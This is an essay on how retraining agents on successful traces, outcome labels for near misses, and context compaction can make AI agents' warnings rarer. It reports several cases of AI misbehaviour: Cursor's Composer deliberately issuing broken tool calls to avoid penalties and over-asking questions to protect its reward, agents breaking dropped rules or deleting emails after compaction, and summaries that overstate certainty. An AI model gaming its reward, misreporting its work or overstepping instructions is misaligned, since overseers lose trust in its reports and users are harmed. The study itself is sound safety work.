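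change in trait = covariance of ω and s.

This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. A trait spreads if the outputs that gain probability tend to have it, whether or not the trait caused the gain. For the invented filter, s is 1 for a trace with a warning and 0 otherwise. The covariance is −0.99 percentage points, which equals the fall in the share of traces with warnings from 2% to 1.01%.

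Their main experiment concerns deference to users, which is nearly the opposite of objecting. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, with prompts that included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change throughout.

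The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and very simple sums, so it is weak evidence about large agents. But the same mechanism could plausibly make objections rarer even if training never penalizes them, because going along with users' instructions correlates with success when those instructions are usually sound. Soubki and colleagues add that selection can neither increase nor reduce a trait that no output shows, so rewarding good objections has no effect once a model never objects.

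Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers another quantitative framework for why some traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to work out what earns reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a strategy that starts out very rare can dominate if the training is varied enough. Varied training could therefore make warnings either rarer or more common. Finishing the task earns reward almost everywhere, while a warning earns it only where the grader gives credit for one. If enough graders did, even a rare habit of warning might spread.

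### What developers' filters keep

Pan and colleagues describe an example of filtering for success. A large model attempted about 15,000 synthetic command-line tasks, producing 14,040 runs, of which 5,004 passed all the tests. The same model, using a separate reasoning phase, then reviewed the passing runs and removed those in which the task revealed its own solution or the interaction was too short to teach much. That left 3,221 runs, or 23% of the original set.

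An agent that reads a settings file, notices a contradiction and stops to ask would probably fail at both stages, because it would not pass the tests and its run would be short. The model also attempted the tasks without a reasoning phase, so it produced less text in which a doubt could appear. Still, training on the filtered data raised the share of tasks that the larger of the two models solved in a standard test of terminal skills from 4.1% to 31.8%. Developers would find it hard to give up a gain of that size to keep a few warnings. The process ran only once, from a strong model to weaker ones, so it doesn't show what happens over several rounds.

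*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, concludes that training data for these agents underrepresent recoverable failures. Examples include failed installations, decisions to undo a change and false assumptions about the environment, which the agent in the migration case also made. Filters that keep only successful traces can remove the steps that would teach a model to diagnose a problem and recover. The survey also finds that current collections include few unsafe intermediate actions.

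A survey of published work cannot show how much of this shortage comes from filters and how much from tasks that never produced such failures. It also concerns recovery rather than reporting, and an agent can recover from a mistake without telling anyone. Still, a near-miss report requires a near miss, so a collection with few recovered mistakes will have few such reports. Bin and colleagues describe projects that deliberately keep failed or repaired runs, but these projects have their own problems, including unreliable labels and models that learn to repeat repairs.

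Some developers judge how an agent worked as well as what it achieved. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught a model to train other models by having it imitate recorded runs of stronger agents. Their outcome filter kept a run only if the resulting model measurably improved on its task. Their behaviour filter removed runs with bad working habits, such as trying one training recipe after another without examining any failures. They also removed cheating. They then tested agents trained on differently filtered runs, giving each agent five hours to improve a small model. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and 100 meant matching the small model's official instruction-tuned version.

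| Runs used for training | Average score | Settings with at least one successful training run |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour filter only | 30.66 | 12 of 12 |
| Outcome filter only | 26.13 | 10 of 12 |
| Both filters | 53.29 | 12 of 12 |

Twelve settings are too few to draw much from the gap between 30.66 and 26.13, but the gain from combining the filters is large, so attention to process need not reduce performance. The behaviour filter did not necessarily protect warnings, however. None of the bad habits that Gao and colleagues list is a failure to report a problem, and such a filter can favour warnings only if its criteria include them. The team also left summaries of the agents' reasoning out of the training examples, so a doubt that appeared only in a summary would have been lost even if the run passed both filters.

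The same experiment shows how an outcome filter can remove a whole type of situation. Runs on difficult mathematics rarely produced a measurable improvement, so the filter removed most of them. The agent trained with both filters scored zero on AIME, a demanding mathematics contest, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to the missing runs. However, the agent trained with only the behaviour filter also scored zero, while the one trained with only the outcome filter scored 4.12, which casts some doubt on their explanation. Keeping unsuccessful runs was evidently not enough to teach the skill. For warnings, a collection of failed runs may likewise be of little use unless some of them show an agent responding well.

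There is also evidence that removing examples of a behaviour does not reliably remove it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report work at Google DeepMind on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, in this case written by another model, the teacher. They studied unwanted traits including confusion about the date and willingness to blackmail somebody in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The remaining answers from the original teacher apparently still passed the traits on.

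If warnings work the same way, a successor could inherit some of its predecessor's tendency to warn from routine traces, even after a filter had removed every explicit warning. The fall from 60% to 4.5% would then overstate the loss, because it is based on the successor learning only from what agents visibly did in near-miss situations. But routine traces could also transmit carelessness. Each model in the loop also teaches the next, so the protection would weaken if each one warned a little less than the last.

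### When a reward made pauses multiply

Selection can also make an agent stop too often, as Cursor found with Composer, its coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop in which the company deploys a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. Each cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so the company can update the model several times a day. Each update is much smaller than the complete retraining in the calculations above. In a comparison with live users, the method raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

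The first problem came from a filter. Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. A discarded example could not receive a negative reward, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by deliberately issuing a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

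The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however often the model asked. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

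Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a good edit, loses 1 for a bad edit and scores 0 for pausing to ask a question. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected score of −0.2, so training on this score would favor asking. Rejection sampling would favor the edit, because an unanswered question counts as a failure, just like a bad edit, while the risky edit has a 40% chance of entering the training set. Whether pauses spread or disappear therefore depends on how they are rewarded relative to the agent's other options, not only on how rare they are.

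An increase in clarifying questions can look like growing caution without providing more useful warnings. Composer's questions protected its score, and a user could not easily have told them apart from questions that protected the code. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the new reward also suppressed questions that users needed, but their account shows that a company can correct this kind of drift within a fast loop if it monitors the right rate. A fall in warnings, which were rare to begin with, would be much harder to notice than a steep fall in editing in a product meant to edit code.

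Developers can also reward caution directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of measures, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. A reward for good warnings in some settings could therefore plausibly carry over to others. The study did not include retraining models on their own logs, so it does not show whether such gains would survive later rounds of filtering for success.

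*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, analyses a simplified model of an AI system that its developer keeps retraining on its interactions with users. The developer always optimises for what the existing data show and never experiments with alternatives. Even when the system and its users share the same goals, every version of the problem carries some chance that the process will settle on a worse outcome than the best available one. In some versions, the system ends up worse than it started. A loop of this kind could permanently lose a useful objection, because once an agent stops raising it, the new data contain no runs in which raising it helped.

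## How near misses come to be recorded as successes

Even when agents still raise objections, correct ones may go unrewarded, because an outcome label records only how a run ended. A near miss ends well, so it usually counts as a success. The migration trace therefore enters the training set, and training reinforces both the sentence that reported the danger and the much longer stretch in which the agent ran a destructive script without confirming which database it would reach.

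How near misses are labelled can decide which habit a filter favours. In a hypothetical example, two groups of agents each run 1,000 migrations. Agents in the first group skip the check on the database address. Twenty of their runs reach the live database, and in ten of those a lock or other luck prevents any damage. Agents in the second group always check, which keeps them off the live database but pushes 15 runs past their time limit.

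| | Uneventful runs | Near misses | Damaged or unfinished | Pass rate if near misses count as successes | Pass rate if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents skip the check | 980 | 10 | 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Agents check | 985 | 0 | 15 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The filter slightly favours skipping the check when near misses are labelled as successes, as they usually are, and would slightly favour checking if they were labelled as failures. The odds shift by only about half a percent per round either way, but the label on ten runs out of 2,000 determines the direction.

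Nobody seems to have studied how AI developers label near misses. Researchers have studied for decades how airlines, space agencies and other organizations judge them. That research is relevant to labelling, but it cannot show how training on those labels affects a model.

### Why a correct warning can look like a false alarm

A harmless outcome also makes the warning look mistaken. Suppose agents raise 100 objections, half of them about a real hazard, and users overrule every one. If a real hazard causes damage one time in ten, five runs end badly. The other 95 end without damage, although the agent was right in 45 of them. Anyone who judged the objections by results would conclude that 5% were justified, when the true figure is 50%.

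If users had accepted all 100 objections, nothing would have gone wrong, but the log would still show 100 delays with no visible benefit. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a study of how organizations learn from repeated decisions, starts from the related problem that different kinds of error produce different amounts of observable feedback. A company that approves a bad project sees it fail, but may never find out that a project it rejected was good. An agent's warning is hard to evaluate for the same reason, since the trace records the delay it caused but not the failure it prevented.

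### How people judge near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people allow for luck in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager was rated about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. According to the summary for managers in *Management Insights* (2008), participants also thought the manager deserved promotion more after a near miss than after a failure, even though the decisions were the same.

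So people who could read what happened still graded a near miss about the same as a success. *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations*, which concerns industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, defines near-miss errors as departures from a goal or standard that have neutral outcomes. A pass-or-fail label has no value for a neutral outcome, so it records a near miss as a success.

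In a second set of studies by Dillon and Tinsley, participants who had information about a near miss were more likely to choose a risky option than participants without it. People felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and the researchers concluded that ordinary learning from evidence mostly did not explain the effect. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a vivid near-miss report could make its readers less careful, because they would associate the hazard with a good ending. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports similar concerns about pilots, whose judgement of past close calls is subject to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result.

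Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake, however. Sandman's *Warning, or False Alarm?* contrasts people who know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident with people who don't. Safety professionals know the ratio, or think they do, so they take a near miss as a reminder of a danger they already believed in. Someone who doesn't know the ratio may reasonably take a harmless outcome as evidence that the behaviour is fairly safe.

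A reviewer might think it equally likely that a certain mistake does damage half the time or one time in 100, which gives an overall risk of 25.5%. One harmless case lowers this to 17.4%, and five lower it to 2.6%. That reasoning is correct if the reviewer knows only how each case ended. But the migration trace also shows that nothing happened because another process had locked the table. Five such traces would be evidence about how often tables are locked, but not that an agent can safely empty a live table. An outcome label discards the explanation, so these cases wrongly appear to show that the mistake is low-risk.

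### Which near misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, looked for learning outside the laboratory, using data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a statistical method suited to counts of rare events, which compares each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

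A press release on the study, *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), gives the number of airlines as 64 and lists some of the neglected events, including incapacitated crew members, faults in cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, traffic congestion on taxiways, and "nuisance warnings and false alarms". So even in the industry that Madsen considers most attentive to near misses, organizations did not measurably learn from a group of events that includes warnings followed by no harm.

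Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. A grader with a fixed list of criteria would work similarly. It could penalize deleting files without permission if that were on the list, but it would probably pass a run that almost went wrong in a new way, even though a warning would be most informative in that case.

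Madsen and colleagues treat the airlines' lack of improvement as a missed opportunity, but if taxiway congestion and nuisance alarms seldom lead to accidents, paying more attention to them might not have noticeably improved an airline's safety record. Airlines also have too many errors to investigate them all, so some triage is unavoidable. Madsen cites studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Sorting by visible danger is a sensible way to begin, though it leaves out hazards that nobody has recognized yet.

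Even experts sometimes cannot say what a near miss means. Georgetown University's account describes a month of surveillance data in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways of four airports, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times in 253,360 interactions between aircraft at Atlanta and 6 times in 64,607 at Minneapolis–St. Paul. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta is running a greater risk or has become more skilled at moving aircraft close together. The account says near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but by the counts it gives, Atlanta's rate per interaction was about 11% lower, so the ranking of the two airports apparently depends on the denominator.

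In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, the classic treatment of the problem, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organizations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. An organization can learn more from each event by examining it in more detail and from more points of view, or it can simulate events that might have happened but did not. A near miss suits both approaches because it provides most of an accident's detail without the damage. March and colleagues do not promise that either approach leads to valid knowledge. They point out that an organization must both agree on what an event meant and interpret it correctly, and that these aims can conflict.

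### How repeated success changed the meaning of the Challenger warnings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings in a booster rocket joint had failed to seal in the cold, and hot gas burned through the joint. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to the launch and presented data on how the rings deteriorated at low temperatures. Their managers overruled them. Popular accounts, including one by New Space Economy, attribute the decision to pressure from NASA and to groupthink.

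The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers had found damaged ones after earlier flights, beginning with the second shuttle mission in 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and returned, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, nobody had to break a rule or hide a report for this to happen, and some of the engineers who objected the night before the launch had taken part in the earlier approvals.

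The warnings were therefore on record, but twenty-four missions had returned safely, so the reports of damaged rings could be read as evidence that the joint tolerated damage. To win the argument, the engineers had to show in one evening, with incomplete data, why this launch differed from launches they had approved. Their case would have been even weaker without the earlier reports, but the reports were not enough to win it.

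The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that engineers and managers had compared temperature with ring damage only for flights on which damage occurred. Those flights show no obvious pattern. The flights with undamaged rings had all launched in warmer weather, so including them makes the link between cold and damage clear. A separate collection containing only warnings would have the same gap, because finding what the warnings have in common requires comparing them with uneventful runs.

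An accident in 2000 followed a similar course, though apparently no one objected. Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. Its pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before. Georgetown University's account calls this a clear example of normalization of deviance. Logs of the earlier landings would have contained no warning to preserve, because all of those landings would have looked like successes.

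### How organizations keep a lesson and lose its reasons

NASA changed its procedures after *Challenger*, but a second shuttle, *Columbia*, was lost in 2003 after foam debris struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles regularly on earlier missions. In *Management Insights*, Dillon and Tinsley say that NASA's engineers and managers appear to have become less worried about it with each successful flight. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) describe a wider pattern in which a serious error draws an organization's attention to safety, but attention drifts back to other goals as time passes without another.

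Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, suggest why the memory of an accident might fade even in an organization that still follows the rules it adopted afterwards. They write that organizations store experience in *routines*, a term that covers rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. People who were not there can learn the lesson from a routine, but not the history behind it. For example, a company might respond to the settings-file incident with a rule that agents must confirm the database address before every migration. An employee who joins three years later sees a step that takes a minute and has never caught anything. If nobody remembers the near miss, dropping the step looks like an improvement.

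Levitt and March also observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. A routine becomes more likely to be repeated when it accompanies success and less likely when it accompanies failure, much as in rejection sampling. But when an organization is doing well, almost any routine accompanies success. Levitt and March call the result *superstitious learning*, in which the experience of learning is convincing but the link between action and outcome is wrong. An organization that always succeeds reinforces whatever its people happened to do early on. The same could happen to agents as they improve. If 99% of runs pass, a pass is weak evidence of which of the agent's habits were safe.

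Organizations also leave things out deliberately. Recording takes resources, and managers sometimes declare that an exception sets no precedent. Levitt and March see a benefit in such declarations, which let an organization bend a rule once without changing it. In NASA's reviews, by contrast, each tolerated flaw became a precedent. A training set has no way to mark an exception unless its developer adds one. When an agent skips a check for a good reason, its trace looks like that of any other successful run, and the successor learns from it in the same way.

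### What learning from success leaves out

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a bias that arises whenever learners repeat what has worked. If they overrate an option, they try it again and discover the mistake, but if they underrate it, they stop trying it and never find out. The paper illustrates this with Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

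A small example shows the size of the effect. In 1,000 companies, agents begin escalating unclear cases to a human. Each escalation has a 60% chance of being worthwhile, scored +1, and a 40% chance of wasting time, scored −1, so its true average value is +0.2. After one trial, 400 companies have had a bad result and give up, with an estimate of −1. The other 600 try once more. Of these, 360 get a second good result and estimate +1, while 240 get a bad one and estimate 0. The average estimate across all the companies is

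(400 × (−1) + 360 × 1 + 240 × 0) / 1,000 = −0.04.

A useful practice now looks slightly harmful on average, although nobody misread a result. If every company had tried it twice, the average estimate would have been +0.2.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when learners only choose an option less often after a poor result, rather than avoiding it completely. In the same example, if companies try escalation once more after a bad first result and nine more times after a good one, the average estimate is about +0.01, still well below the truth. Denrell also shows that most learners who use Bayes' rule correctly will underestimate an option's value.

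Another distortion affects people who learn by studying others. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that the companies available for study are mostly survivors. Failed companies have closed or changed their approach, and Krakovsky (2004), writing about Denrell's work, reports that data about their strategies tends to disappear with them. A practice that leads to either great success or ruin can then look excellent, even if it does nothing for average performance.

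Suppose 1,000 agent runs check the database address and score 6 each, because checking takes time. Another 1,000 skip the check, and half of them score 10 while the other half score 2. Both groups average 6. A filter that keeps every run scoring at least 5 removes the 500 runs that scored 2, so the remaining runs that skipped the check average 10. Anyone who studied only the runs that passed the filter would conclude that skipping the check adds four points.

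A model that only imitates the remaining runs would respond differently, because it copies how often agents did something and does not compare average scores. Of the 1,500 runs left, two-thirds include the check, up from half, so this filter would teach more checking. If the developer raised the minimum score to 8, every remaining run would skip the check. Raising the threshold can therefore turn a filter that favours caution into one that removes it, even with the same runs and grader. Developers who train only on the highest-scoring attempts should probably worry about this more than those who keep everything that passes.

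### Where the analogy with retraining holds and fails

The bias in labels carries over most directly. A test that inspects only the final database uses less information than the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments had. A language model acting as grader could read the whole trace and detect the luck, though it may have learned from human writing to judge decisions by their results. A developer can at least remove the ending from the trace and have the model grade the decision without the outcome. People who already know the result cannot easily set it aside, so this is one of the few places where automated review has a clear advantage.

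The hot-stove effect applies less well here because plain rejection sampling keeps no running estimate of the value of escalation. If escalations and other runs have the same true pass rate, the share of escalations drifts only by chance, as in the neutral model. A hot-stove effect is more likely to come from the people who run the loop. If a developer adds an instruction to escalate and removes it after poor results in the first week, they will collect no further evidence about it.

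Human organizations can also hold conflicting memories of the same event. Levitt and March describe "deviant memories" that subgroups maintain against the official version, and that become influential when power changes hands. Boisjoly could explain after the accident what the objection had been and why. When a company serves thousands of customers from one set of weights, there is no such subgroup among the model's copies, since they have all had the same training. The nearest equivalents are stored logs, earlier versions of the model and staff who remember, which are useful only if somebody consults them.

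In other respects, a model has advantages over an organization. Levitt and March explain that organizations lose lessons when experienced people leave before passing them on, and that people struggle to retrieve old knowledge they rarely use. A developer that has kept its logs can train a successor on all of them at once, including a warning from five years ago. Agents also see far more cases than a human team does. A team that carries out ten migrations a year would wait 10,000 years, on average, for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 migrations, while a developer that collects a million migration traces can expect ten examples in a single round.

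Those ten examples may not be independent, however, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Levitt and March similarly caution that when organizations pool overlapping experience, people exaggerate how much evidence they have, and part of what each organization learns repeats what it already knew.

The difference is greatest in simulation. March and colleagues recommend imagining what might have happened, and Levitt and March warn that hypothetical histories introduce their own errors. When an agent runs in a test environment, a developer can often replay the event instead of imagining it, by restoring the state just before the mistake, removing the lock on the table and letting the agent continue. If nine of ten replays empty the table, the developer has evidence for labelling the original run a near miss. This works only if the developer can copy the environment,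 which is rarely possible for a customer's live systems.

Frequent retraining probably hurts the model. Levitt and March argue that an organization that changes frequently tends to drift at random instead of improving, because it modifies a situation before anyone has understood it. Denrell and March find that slower and less precise learning weakens the bias against options that look bad at first, but also prolongs the use of options that really are bad. Cursor's five-hour loop could run about 34 times a week, so a type of near miss that occurs once a week would be absent from the new data in all but one cycle.

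## What summaries of agent histories leave out

Filters and graders can act only on what a trace still contains. On long tasks, the software around an agent shortens the history several times before the run ends, so a warning may be gone before anyone labels the run. Research on this shortening is recent and deals almost entirely with users' instructions. Experiments on how models and people retell information are more relevant to warnings, but their results conflict on whether a warning becomes weaker or stronger as it is retold.

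### How compaction works

Agent software starts compaction when the tokens in use reach a set threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). A model, usually the one doing the task, summarizes the work so far. The software then discards the history and opens a new context with the summary and a request to continue. Some tools also keep the latest exchange word for word. When the new context reaches the threshold, the model summarizes the old summary together with everything that has happened since. Whatever one summary omits is therefore missing from later ones too, unless the agent comes across it again in a file or a tool result.

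What a summary leaves out depends largely on how the request is worded. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that in 21 of them the developers ask for decisions or next steps. They sorted the requested content into facts, decisions, plans and the user's intent, with no category for doubts or warnings. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, requires summaries to have five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending requests from the user, and exact identifiers. In the invented migration, the address of the live database would probably be kept under exact identifiers, and the corrected setting might be kept under decisions. No heading covers the fact that the script nearly emptied the wrong table. OpenClaw's developers also tell the model to record who disagreed, but that instruction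 is about messages from different users and does not mention the agent's own objections.

A summary can reasonably leave out the near miss if the only aim is to finish the job. Once the agent has corrected the address, it can complete the migration without remembering what almost happened.

How much this matters for training depends on what the developer stores. The *SWE-chat* transcripts still contain the conversation before each compaction, so a warning there stays in the log. But the agent writes its closing message from the summary. If the near miss happened before a compaction and the summary left it out, the user learns only that the migration is finished. A developer who trains on closing messages, or on the part of each run after the last compaction, also loses the near miss. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor also makes summaries part of training, by having Composer summarize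 its own work inside the reinforcement-learning loop. If a run scores well, training can then make its summary more probable even if the summary left out a warning.

### What happens to users' instructions

Salle and colleagues examined what compaction removes from agent histories in two settings. In the first, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules, which forbade them to copy the original, use the internet or base their version on the original. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Averages by model ranged from 0.51 omitted rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

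About 36% of the rules were left in the tenth summary. Less than 3% would have been left if every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, so the loss slows down. For the two models with very large context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores barely changed whether compaction came early or late, so a developer who monitored only scores would probably not notice the loss.

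The second setting was real work, for which the team sampled 44 *SWE-chat* sessions with at least one compaction. They used a model to extract every constraint that the user had stated earlier and that still applied, 269 in total. A judge model then checked whether an agent could identify each one from the next summary alone. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven.

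| Kind of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 19% |

A second judge from a different model family was stricter, finding that 24.5% of instructions were dropped overall, but it found the same gap between instructions about the product and instructions about conduct. Salle and colleagues attribute the gap to what the agent can recover from the code. If a user asks for a search box and the agent has built one, it is still in the code after compaction. If the user asks the agent to pause for review between phases, the code contains no trace of that request. They also suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without such constraints, though not correctly.

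It is less clear whether dropping a constraint changed what agents did. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of the 137 preserved ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (August 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much heavier losses when they studied *side constraints*, instructions that govern how an agent carries out a task without changing its goal. They first had an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message that did not authorize any deletion, such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user restated the instruction in that message, the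 number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, and the summarizing methods kept 17% of the instructions on average. They also tested 126 constraints that real users had written in GitHub issues, and the best method kept 28.6%. Instructions about process were lost most often. An instruction was more likely to survive if it came late in the history or if the user repeated it. In one set of histories, the better methods kept about 90% of instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer when it was 100,000.

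These rates are far below 81%, partly because Salle and colleagues also counted requirements for the product. Without those, by their own counts, the summaries still kept about 74%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on open-weight models and usually placed a single instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. In two of their three scenarios, they had assembled that history from separate conversations. The ranking of which kinds of instructions survive is therefore more dependable than any one rate, and in both studies instructions about how to work were among the least likely to survive.

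Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether a lost rule leads to a violation. Each episode gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request to break it. With the rule in view, none of the seven models complied. After one compaction, they complied in 30% of episodes. In 81 compacted episodes checked by three judge models, agents never broke a rule that had survived in the summary, but broke 40% of those that had not. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The violation rate was 60% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when Chen put it back.

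Chen's results are compatible with the uncertain ones from real sessions, because a forbidden request always followed in Chen's episodes, while half of the constraints dropped in the real sessions never came up again. A lost warning would presumably also do no visible harm until somebody ran another migration with the same settings file.

Which model wrote the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model. Companies that use a cheaper model for this job may therefore be affecting how much the summaries leave out, and a good task score would not show it.

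The losses were greatest for rules that only one organization would have. Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models often refuse to break those norms even if nobody has mentioned them. Iterated learning produces a similar difference, since prior expectations can restore general caution but not knowledge of one company's settings file.

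### Whether warnings would go the same way

These studies all measured instructions from users or organizations, not warnings written by agents. The result would carry over only if a warning resembles an instruction about how to work, in that the files the agent leaves behind don't show it and the next step doesn't depend on it. The developer would also have to train on the shortened history, or the agent would have to use it to write its report.

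A near miss seems to fit these conditions well. The corrected settings file shows the right address but not what the wrong one almost caused. An overruled objection fits too, because a list of decisions would include the chosen plan, and perhaps the reasons for it, but not necessarily the case against it. An unanswered escalation does not fit. The agent cannot proceed without the answer, so a summary written to continue the task should mention the question. Once the answer arrives, the summary may record only the decision.

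Warnings may also survive summarization better than instructions do. Users tend to give instructions at the start, while an agent can put a warning in its closing message, after the last compaction. Even a warning from the middle of a run is closer to the next summary than the user's first message, and Wang and colleagues found that later text survives better. If the problem persists, the agent may also encounter it again and repeat the warning.

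Salle and colleagues' comparison also doesn't quite test the hypothesis, because product requirements were more than twice as common in their sample as instructions about how to work. Researchers could use their method to test it directly by extracting agents' warnings from the same transcripts, matching them with equally rare statements of other kinds, and counting how many of each reach the next summary. They would probably need far more than 44 sessions, because agents in *SWE-chat* seldom stop to ask anything.

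Summaries also contain things that were never in the history. Min and Chen checked OpenClaw's summaries against tool results and the previous summary, and found no source for up to 67.7% of the open to-dos. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the agent caused the failure by carrying out an entry in the summary. One user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the meditation line instead of answering "no". A summary could turn a doubt into a decision in the same way.

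Min and Chen's remedy is to delete every entry that has no source in the tool results or the previous summary. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But the judge model that makes these deletions checks for concrete information such as values, names and results, and a bare objection gives only the agent's interpretation. The method would therefore tend to delete "this plan is a mistake" and keep a near-miss report that quotes an error message. Min and Chen did not study warnings, and each of their tasks consisted of one instruction that stayed visible throughout. Still, a developer who used this method to make agents more reliable could lose objections as a side effect.

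### Conclusions that travel without their doubts

James March and Herbert Simon described a similar loss among people in *Organizations* (1958). They called it *uncertainty absorption* when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender. After several such steps, a tentative judgement can reach the top of an organization as a fact, although nobody has learned anything new.

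The presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the contractor's engineers still opposed it. Managers below them had treated the matter as settled and passed on only the recommendation to launch. An agent that summarizes its work as "All checks pass" makes a similar omission if it was unsure which database it had checked.

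Models often make statements sound more certain when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, validated against ratings from 129 people, judged whether each new version expressed more or less certainty. Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

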